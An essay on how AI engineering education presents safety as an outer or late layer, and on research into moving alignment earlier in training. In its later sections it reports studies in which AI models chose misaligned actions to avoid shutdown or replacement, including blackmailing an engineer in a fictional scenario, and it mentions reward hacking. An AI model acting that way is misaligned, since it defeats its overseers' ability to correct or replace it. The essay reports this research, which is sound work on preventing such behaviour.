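# How machine learning courses, engineering roadmaps and job descriptions present AI safety and alignment

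## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI engineer builds products on existing AI models, usually without training them. Typical products are customer service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that answer questions about a company's documents. People learn the work from university courses, online roadmaps, bootcamps and certificates, and employers describe it in job advertisements. Much of this material touches on AI safety, which means preventing harm from AI systems, and alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Critics say the material teaches engineers to see safety and alignment as things added at the end: a last lecture, a last stage of training, or a filter around a finished model.

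*AI Engineer* is a public study plan on roadmap.sh, a site that says it has more than 2.8 million registered users. The November 2025 version starts with pre-trained models and OpenAI's programming interface, then turns to a module on "AI Safety and Ethics". The module covers bias, privacy, adversarial testing and prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in a model's input. The note *OpenAI Moderation API* introduces a service that screens text for hate speech, violence, self-harm and adult content. Another note, *Constraining outputs and inputs*, describes length limits, fixed answer formats and filters, and calls such constraints crucial for "model safety, alignment, and utility". The plan then moves on to open-source models, document retrieval and AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a user's behalf.

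The safety module sits in the middle of the roadmap, but nearly every measure in it is added around a model that somebody else has already trained. To judge whether she has learned to treat safety as an afterthought, we need to know something about how these products are made and who does which part of the work.

### How a language model product comes to exist

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes building a model as a series of stages that often overlap and that different companies may carry out. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, and can already remove harmful content or passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text from this collection, which takes weeks or months on tens or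 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of language and fact, but mostly it just continues whatever text it receives.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for outputs people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and reward it for answers a program can check, such as working code. They alternate training and testing until the model meets their specification. Much of a model's readiness to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

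Next someone builds the application layer, the software around the model: prompts, retrieval, tools, permissions, filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's 2025 products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Deployment makes the system available to users. Monitoring continues for as long as people use it, and the company changes the product as problems turn up.

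Few organisations can do all of this, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Model providers do the pretraining and most of the post-training, while the developer the roadmap is written for works almost entirely in the application layer. Suppose she builds a support assistant that answers an online shop's customers and can issue refunds. She chooses the model, writes its instructions, decides whether it may refund $500 without a person's approval, and reads the logs afterwards, but she has no access to the pretraining data.

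Safety work divides along the same line. Engineers who can't change the model itself do their safety work outside it, whatever they believe about where safety measures belong. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for outside developers, recommends that they add moderation, human oversight and adversarial testing. OpenAI applies other safeguards itself, including safety classifiers and monitoring for misalignment. It also has a team, described in the job advertisement *Software Engineer, API Safety*, that designs systems to help developers "apply safeguards tailored to the risk profile" of their own applications.

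### What "safety" means, and to whom

Safety engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, used the word "safety" before it was applied to AI. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* that the international standard IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health, property or the environment. They write that the terminology "fractured" as companies put AI into general-purpose software.

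One division is between safety and alignment. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains it with a self-driving car. A system requirement states what the car should do, such as getting into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits what the car may do to others in the process. For example, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf classes alignment with the system requirements, since it concerns whether a system does what people want from it. A system can do what people want and still hurt someone. If the shop's owner wants fewer refunds and the assistant talks customers out of money the shop owes them, the assistant meets the owner's intent but harms the customers. Khlaaf argues that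 developers who equate safety with meeting intent have been able to "abdicate safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that safety is also confused with keeping a model's capabilities from spreading.

Product teams tend to use "safe" in a more everyday sense, for a product that does not produce offensive text, leak private data or help people who want to abuse it. OpenAI, for example, has advertised a software engineering job in AI safety that involves building anti-abuse and content moderation infrastructure. The roadmap's module also uses the term in this sense. Under Khlaaf's definitions, prompt injection would be a security topic rather than a safety one, because an outsider is attacking the system, rather than the system harming people.

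Alignment researchers worry about a different danger, one that can come from the model itself with no attacker involved. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces their usage to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI far more capable than people as a threat to human existence, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a technical agenda. One of its problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Alignment researchers' most extreme concern is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, say alignment research aims to ensure that AI systems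 do not cause harm, which is the merger that Khlaaf rejects.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a broad definition: research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as bioterrorism and runaway agents. They argue that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Broad definitions also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues include harm from malicious misuse, whereas *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm. Readers therefore learn rather little from the statement that a course "covers AI safety" unless they know which harms the teacher has in mind.

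The meaning of "alignment" also varies. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) note in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that post-training is also called "the alignment phase". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, leaves RLHF and similar methods off its map of safety measures because most alignment methods "are not safety-specific" and shape a model's general behaviour too. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) uses the word more broadly. It covers training-time alignment, which updates a model's parameters, and inference-time alignment, which works while the model is in use. In one version of inference-time alignment, which many engineers would call a guardrail, a small separate model screens each request and writes a short report before the request goes forward.

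### Guardrails, evals and threat models

A guardrail is a check outside the model that screens or limits its inputs, outputs or actions. In the shop, a moderation filter is a guardrail, and so is a rule that sends every refund above $100 to a staff member.

Responsible AI is the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and safety together. Safety can have a fairly technical meaning in this work. In a workbook for the British public sector, the Alan Turing Institute divides it into accuracy and performance, reliability, security, and robustness, and gives advice on them for every stage of a project.

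Evals are tests of how a model or an AI product behaves, and whether they concern safety depends on what they measure. CodeHarborHub's *AI Engineer Roadmap (2026)*, from a small tutorial site, introduces evals as a way to measure hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety evaluation" for tests of whether a system can produce harmful outputs, such as hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and a team can run evals every day without running any tests of this kind.

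A threat model is an explicit account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and which parts of the system are trusted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that in tests of a model's resistance to attack, it spells out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Khlaaf considers threat modelling a poor fit for harms that AI systems cause, because it protects a system from its surroundings, and safety requires protecting the surroundings from the system. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean finding out how an AI system could be exploited, misused or otherwise cause harm. This looser sense is more useful for judging what engineers look for, because it can include problems that start with the model.

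Two engineers could write quite different threat models for the refund assistant. One might list fraudulent and abusive customers but trust the assistant itself. The other might also consider what happens if the assistant misreads the returns policy or treats closing tickets quickly as its goal. The moderation filter wouldn't catch those errors, because a courteous message that wrongly refunds $500 contains nothing for it to flag.

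### Three senses of "last"

When critics say that safety comes last, they may be talking about a course, a training run or a piece of software.

"Late in a syllabus" means that students reach the topic in the final weeks or the final module. Courses may place it there because students need to know what a language model is before they can follow a lecture on RLHF.

One version of the complaint is that alignment comes late in training, which concerns how developers make a model. Aydin and colleagues argue this forcefully, saying that models pick up most of their skills in pretraining and that alignment follows as "only an afterthought", which leaves it easy to undo. They want developers to build values into the training text from the start. Their argument does not depend on how anyone teaches engineers.

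"Outermost" describes where the protection sits in the deployed system's architecture. It surrounds the model without changing the model's internals. It does not have to act last, since an input filter is the first component to process a customer's message.

The place of safety in a syllabus doesn't always match its place in the system being built. A course from KodeKloud, an online training company, has students add OpenAI's Moderation API in its "final section", so safety comes late in the syllabus and is the outermost part of the product. Li's *Week 15*, from a course on the security of emerging systems, also reaches alignment late, but it gives half an hour to safety by design and constitutional AI, a way of training a model against written principles, and both concern how the system is built. The roadmap puts safety fairly early in the sequence but on the outside of the model.

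A system with an outer layer of protection can also have inner ones. Defence in depth means using several different protections so that one failure does not cause harm. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring. Two students can write identical code for a moderation filter but learn different things about safety if one is taught that the filter is one layer of several and the other is taught that it is the whole of safety.

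### Placement, definition and effect

The criticism bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The claim about placement is that engineers meet safety late in their courses, or as the outermost part of a product. Readers can check most of this in documents by looking up the week in which a syllabus covers safety, its share of marks in an exam outline, or the position of its module in a roadmap. Whether developers leave alignment until late in training is a question for technical research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers another way to arrange the subject. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems covers specification, then design and implementation, then verification, so the work starts with defining what the system is for. Courses that followed this order would count against the claim. A syllabus records what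 a teacher planned, so it can't show what students learned.

The claim about definition is that engineers learn a narrow meaning of safety, which includes offensive output and hostile users but excludes models that pursue the wrong goal and products that do harm while working as intended. The relevant evidence is the content of modules, the duties in job descriptions, and engineers' answers when an interviewer asks what could go wrong. Good placement would not correct a narrow definition, because a course could cover safety every week and discuss only profanity filters.

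Both matter mainly if they change engineers' judgement. The claim about effect is that engineers who learn safety as an added layer go on to write narrower threat models and overlook the model, its permissions or the purpose of the product. This is much harder to test, because surveys and interviews can show what engineers worry about but are bad at showing why. Someone who already fears runaway agents may seek out a course on alignment, and an engineer at a bank may think about fraud because her employer does. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to different lessons, or to different wordings of the same task, then give them a design like the refund assistant and compare the dangers they list. A before-and-after test of a single class is weaker, since students may score higher just by learning the test's vocabulary. Even a good experiment would not show whether engineers who name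 a danger in an exercise would delay a launch because of it.

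## Where the picture of safety as an added layer came from

The picture of safety as a late, separate part of an AI system owes much to diagrams that researchers, engineers and investors drew in 2022 and 2023. The diagrams were meant to explain how companies train language models and how developers build on them, and were mostly not about safety. They reflect an older habit in software engineering of splitting a system into parts and making each part somebody's job.

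### The training pipeline

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a base model, but customers wanted it to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this mismatch misalignment. They set out to align the model with its users' intentions, among which they counted truthfulness and harmlessness. Their diagram of the method has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the team fine-tunes GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trains a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team uses reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

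Pretraining is not in the diagram, so alignment seems to begin once the model exists. The results also made late alignment seem to achieve a lot with few resources. With 40 contractors and three datasets of 13,000 to 33,000 prompts each, the team produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The new models gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests of bias. They also got worse at some standard language tests, which the team called an "alignment tax". Readers can easily take that phrase to mean that alignment takes away from a model's real abilities.

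Ouyang and colleagues qualify this picture in the text of their paper. They note that developers can repeat the second and third steps continuously, and that other researchers had reduced harmful output by filtering the pretraining data. They also write that their method aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to "human values". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, preference training emerged as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify, often in control problems, so it did not start out as a safety patch.

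In May 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, explained to developers at a Microsoft conference how GPT models are trained. His talk, *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), described four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. He said pretraining took 99% of the computing, while the other stages needed only a few chips for hours or days. Safety comes up briefly at the second stage, where contractors are told to write answers that are "helpful, truthful and harmless". He called RLHF "extra steps", taken mainly because people prefer the results. A developer in the audience could have concluded that preference training only improves quality.

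Karpathy covered the dangers near the end of his talk, on a slide headed "Use cases" that listed bias, invented facts and attacks such as prompt injection. He said the limitations could fill a whole talk and that he had no time for the details. But he did give advice on product design, telling developers to stick to low-stakes uses, keep a human in charge, and build copilots rather than autonomous agents. Developers now routinely build autonomous agents, and training no longer follows a single sequence of stages ending in RLHF.

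A cartoon spread the same sequence with a gloomier view of it. In a lecture on the cartoon's history, Lambert traces it to December 2022, when a Twitter user drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and drew the model after RLHF as the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. In February 2023 another user labelled the monster's body as pretraining, a small human face as supervised fine-tuning and the smiley as RLHF, the "cherry on top". Helen Toner used the drawing to explain training to a policy audience, and the engineer Chip Huyen put it in a popular guide to RLHF. Both the cartoon and Karpathy's diagram put alignment last, but in the diagram the last stage finishes the assistant, while in the cartoon it hides something that hasn't changed. Which picture is more accurate is a technical question.

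### The other side of the API

Most developers had no part in any of these stages. In *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, Wang (2023) called their role "AI engineer" and separated it from research at the "API line". An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model that another company runs. He argued that a few large laboratories had hired most of the scarce research talent, so other companies would have to pay to use their models. He estimated that there were about 5,000 language model researchers and about 50 million software engineers. AI engineers would work between these two groups, on the other side of the API line from the researchers. He expected that beginners would no longer start with the research papers.

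Wang described the job's challenges as evaluating models, choosing tools and keeping up with research. The list didn't include safety, and he mentioned prompt injection only in passing, as something people worried about. He named safety only at the end, as other people's job, approvingly citing the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that "AI safety experts" and "AI ethicists" get paid to be doomers while builders have no role of their own. He concluded that "AI Engineers will tame and ride Shoggoth".

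In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), Wang criticised people who let AI write software without much checking. If that software does harm, he said, "you are responsible, not the model". It would therefore be unfair to read the API line as permission to deny responsibility for the consequences.

In the same month as Wang's essay, two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Emerging Architectures for LLM Applications* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), which includes a diagram of the software that surrounds a model. After talking to startup founders and engineers, Bornstein and Radovanovic sorted the tools these people used into 14 categories, from data pipelines to hosting. The category closest to safety is "validation". It includes Guardrails, which checks a model's outputs, Rebuff, which detects prompt injection, and Microsoft's Guidance, which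 Karpathy presented in his talk as a way to force answers into a fixed format. Bornstein and Radovanovic group validation with logging and caching, as operational systems that some developers "also add" when they send a prompt to the model.

Of these pictures, theirs is the closest to the one critics object to. But they were reporting what startups did, and they said that most developers had not explored operational tools in depth. They left agents out because "agents don't really work yet", and their diagram has no category for permissions, which account for much of the danger in a refund assistant.

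Safety gets more room in a later account of how companies deploy these systems. Huyen (2024) starts with a system that only sends a query to a model and returns the answer, then adds five components in order. Guardrails come second, after access to outside information but before "write actions", which let the model change things such as database records. Guardrails are still an addition, though an early one, and she says developers can skip any component if the system works well without it. A minority of teams told her they had left guardrails out because they slow the product down. She counts toxic answers and leaks of private data among the failures that guardrails should catch, along with empty replies, broken formatting and remarks that embarrass the brand. She also recommends preventing leaks within the system itself by not training the model on sensitive data or letting it retrieve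 any.

By 2025 Huyen's scheme no longer had the separate box. *The AI Engineering Stack*, an excerpt from her book, divides the work into application development, model development and infrastructure. None of these layers or their main responsibilities is named after safety. Safety work is spread across the layers. Evaluation, which is partly about "mitigating risks", belongs to the top layer, the removal of toxic data comes under dataset engineering, and monitoring comes under infrastructure. Engineers could learn from this that safety is part of all their work, or they could fail to notice it. Huyen advises them to start at the top layer and move down only as needed, so many will never work on the training data.

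### Why responsibility moves elsewhere

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) offers an explanation for why engineers would accept the boundaries in a diagram as the boundaries of their own responsibility. It attributes this more to how people build software than to AI. Since the 1970s engineers have divided large programs into modules, self-contained parts that hide their inner workings from one another. Someone who uses a module needs to know only what goes in and what comes out. Widder and Nafus argue that this practice is also a way of thinking, in which engineers get used to setting aside whatever lies outside their own part, including the people a finished product might hurt.

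The researchers interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, from companies, universities and open source projects. All but one identified as men. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with that harm was someone else's job, usually at another point in the chain.

An academic who had developed a general method for optimising models said that nothing about its uses concerned him, apart from the general ways people can abuse machine learning. An engineer further along the development chain, who was assembling translation demos from existing open source components, declined full responsibility for the framework because he hadn't built it. He did not think biased translations were his problem either, since the next engineer would know about bias, and in his view the final responsibility lay with the client who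 deployed the service. Even a technical lead who made virtual reality software for defence clients, and was much closer to the users, described programme managers as a buffer that let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Companies reinforced the pattern by how they assigned work. One participant had no time in his week for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user experience researcher thought he might be better suited than a software engineer to fill in an ethics assessment because he talked to customers, but it was not his role. Some teams had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. Others said their companies were too busy growing, or feared that raising ethics with every customer would lose them business.

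Bias and privacy did get attention. Scandals and laws had made both familiar, and Widder and Nafus point out that engineers could turn narrow versions of them into self-contained tasks. One man who did AI research for the military worried more about measurable bias in weapons than about whom his customers would choose to target. In 75 interviews with technologists for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by borrowing authority from automation and numbers. A moderation filter that gives every message a score uses both. If this is right, modular work also affects how engineers define safety, because it favours dangers that can be handled as separate tasks.

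The same people noticed more possible harms when they stepped outside the role of developer. Some thought about their reputations, or about friends who asked whether their work was killing people. The one woman in the study had looked through a client's factory videos, which showed garment workers at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night. The client spoke of "object tracking", but she feared the system would report people for taking a break. Her team kept delaying the project until the client left. Her case suggests that lessons about possible harms may change little if developers have no room to act on them at work.

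The interviews can't establish that modular work caused these attitudes, and Widder and Nafus mention profit as another cause. Their preprint came out two months before ChatGPT, so they were not studying people who build on today's language models. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already reported the same pattern, in which developers passed the main responsibility to users even when they were committed to preventing harm, though one who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some of his users' well-being.

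Later research on supply chains has largely accepted this diagnosis. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment where every participant can plausibly blame another, and *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that sharing responsibility among teams can leave no one answerable. These works are weaker as new evidence about engineers' attitudes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for instance, relies on Widder and Nafus's interviews on this point.

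### The case for dividing responsibility

A good argument on the other side is that people can only answer for what they can change. If an employer asks the developer of the refund assistant to vouch for the model's pretraining data, she can only guess. One of Widder and Nafus's own participants struggled with a privacy questionnaire because it asked about secure storage, which the IT department handled. Widder and Nafus criticise checklists for assuming that everyone can see the whole system. Under one of their three proposals, which accepts modules as they are, a manager would decide which parts of a model card belong to developers, designers, sales staff and lawyers, and each would add what they know. *What's my role?* (2024) similarly proposes that organisations developing safety-critical AI systems use a model of who is responsible for what.

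Specialists may also be better at the work. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project that produced the three-step diagram, and the resulting training changed the model for every customer at once. Karpathy advised ordinary developers not to attempt RLHF themselves because it was unstable and hard to get right. That difficulty is a reason to leave preference training to experts, but it doesn't show that they can look after the finished product, which requires knowing details such as the shop's returns policy that OpenAI's researchers don't know.

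*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact and stay hidden until someone uses the system. A model that tends to please customers may be harmless in a chat window, and permission to refund $500 may be harmless in a fixed program, but together they could cost a shop a lot of money. The paper would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the system, and divide the rest according to what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

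Widder and Nafus's second proposal is aimed at these gaps. Customers would routinely ask suppliers where their data came from and how much they paid the people who labelled it, and suppliers would make misuse harder even where they couldn't prevent it. One team had already removed parts of its toolkit that made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. The third proposal is to reject modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. Their example is a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings with community healthcare workers. It is hard to see how the maker of a general-purpose model could work that way.

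Computer security had a much earlier version of this argument, over whether protection should be "built in" or "bolted on". In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out a principle for building it in, called least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access they need. A firewall is the standard example of bolted-on protection. It helps a company that can't repair the software it has bought, but does much less once an attacker is inside. Microsoft moved towards building security in after 2002, when it halted work on Windows to train its developers and review their code. It also kept its security specialists, who set requirements that ordinary engineers had to meet.

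An AI engineer is in roughly the same position as the company with the firewall, because she has bought a model she can't repair. But she controls the product around it and can build safety into that. Huyen recommends requiring a person's approval before any database command that changes data is run. Similarly, the developer can write the shop's $100 limit on unapproved refunds into the refund system before she connects the assistant.

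## How accurate the picture is technically

"Alignment comes last" was a fair summary of how companies trained chatbots in 2023. It is less accurate now, because researchers have moved part of the work into pretraining, and at least one leading laboratory trains its commercial models on alignment material before training them to chat. The critics' description fits deployed products better, since much of their protection is outside the model, although for some dangers that is the best place for it.

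### How deep alignment goes

The idea that alignment makes only surface changes to an already capable model is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from online forums and how-to sites, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

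Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned safety. The model gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The experiment is good evidence that developers can teach a model a helpful manner with few examples, but much weaker evidence about safety, which was mostly not what Zhou and colleagues meant by "alignment".

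Researchers still dispute the hypothesis, partly because it is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on different kinds of evidence. Some show that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, others that changing a few of its parameters is enough, and others that a good prompt is enough. Critics have exploited undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

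*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions their developers had aligned. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the researchers could measure how much the two versions' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

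In another test, the researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". On 330 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This suggests that the base models had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one, so safety training could achieve a lot by changing only the opening words.

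Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of safety training's effect at the start of an answer to how developers train models. People writing example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal produces almost nothing else for the reward to penalise. The researchers trained on answers that begin badly and then recover, which made the effect reach further into the answer.

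That remedy is a form of post-training, so alignment added late in training can still be deep. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a staged training method. Across three models, the method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and the advantage held well past the opening words. The models that Qi and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so their measurements are weak evidence of how deep safety training goes in current models.

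### Moving safety into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's safe behavior lasts better if training for it starts earlier. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text scored for harmfulness. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to add context. For example, the caption of a lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst material into moral lessons and dialogues where an assistant refuses. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from similar text.

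All the models then had safety fine-tuning, after which nearly all of them refused nearly every request they should have. After further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which are unrelated to safety, the conventionally pretrained model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the model given the full treatment complied with 8.4%. A developer who tested the models only before the maths fine-tuning would have concluded that late alignment was enough.

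Deleting harmful text alone did not help. A model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the conventional one, at 43.8%, probably because its training data had no examples of the kind of request it was supposed to refuse. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, the refusals lowered it to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%. The warning tags lowered it to about 8%, but using them only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%. This is the most direct evidence here for starting early because it compares the same technique at different stages of training, though it comes from small models and a single kind of later training.

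Deletion works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then reviewed some of them, which kept the computing needed for filtering below 1% of that used for training. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They were also more than ten times as resistant as models with only post-training safeguards to attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

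However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied while they were running, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several protections. Even a protection built in at the start of training needs help from the application layer, because the application's developer decides what the model can search.

Starting safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and began the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training text. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when the interventions began after 20% to 60%. Starting at the beginning worked better when they also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

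These experiments mostly concern harmful content. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem closer to alignment researchers' concerns. Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people, and a model might learn to behave like the AIs described there. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with a goal such as avoiding shutdown.

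The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. These documents also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it on the unmatched questions.

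The difference persisted after post-training, in which both models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding the documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents were almost as effective when added only in the last 1% of base-model training, which gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

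Tice and colleagues give a reason not to conclude that pretraining works better than post-training. Their pretraining documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the public safety data they used for post-training was mostly about toxicity and misuse, so post-training might have done better with more relevant examples. The mismatch also shows that a standard training dataset can reflect a narrow definition of safety, whatever engineers learn in class. The scenarios were also multiple-choice questions, because the models were too weak to act as agents.

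### What Anthropic does before post-training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its own use of this approach. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model worked as an agent with tools, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

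The first remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well.

Before chat training, Anthropic now also trains the base model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company has used the techniques in their report on every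 production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They also say that the techniques would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that.

Whether this counts as alignment "before post-training" depends partly on how the stages are labelled. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the documents could belong either to the last part of pretraining or to the first step of post-training, and that outsiders can't tell for certain which because Anthropic doesn't release its base models. Anthropic also reports cleaning and filtering its data throughout the training of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but this is weaker evidence about safety because the steps it mentions include removing duplicates, which any developer would do for quality.

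Midtraining is a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how it might help. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Examples show a model what to do without explaining why, and here the earlier documents supplied the explanation.

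The same team then tested agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone came close to these reductions. But late training still has a large effect. With much more fine-tuning data, training on worked-out reasoning matched the combination on one of the models. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a trial of the same approach on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in which chat fine-tuning was effective at making the desired traits hold in unfamiliar situations.

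The best evidence against relying on early alignment comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which dispatchers assign ships to trade routes. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter even when another choice would be more profitable. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter.

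The model also followed rules inconsistently when they appeared only in the documents. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the seven rules, it followed the remaining two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not show that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of alignment, though they expect companies' actual methods to differ from theirs.

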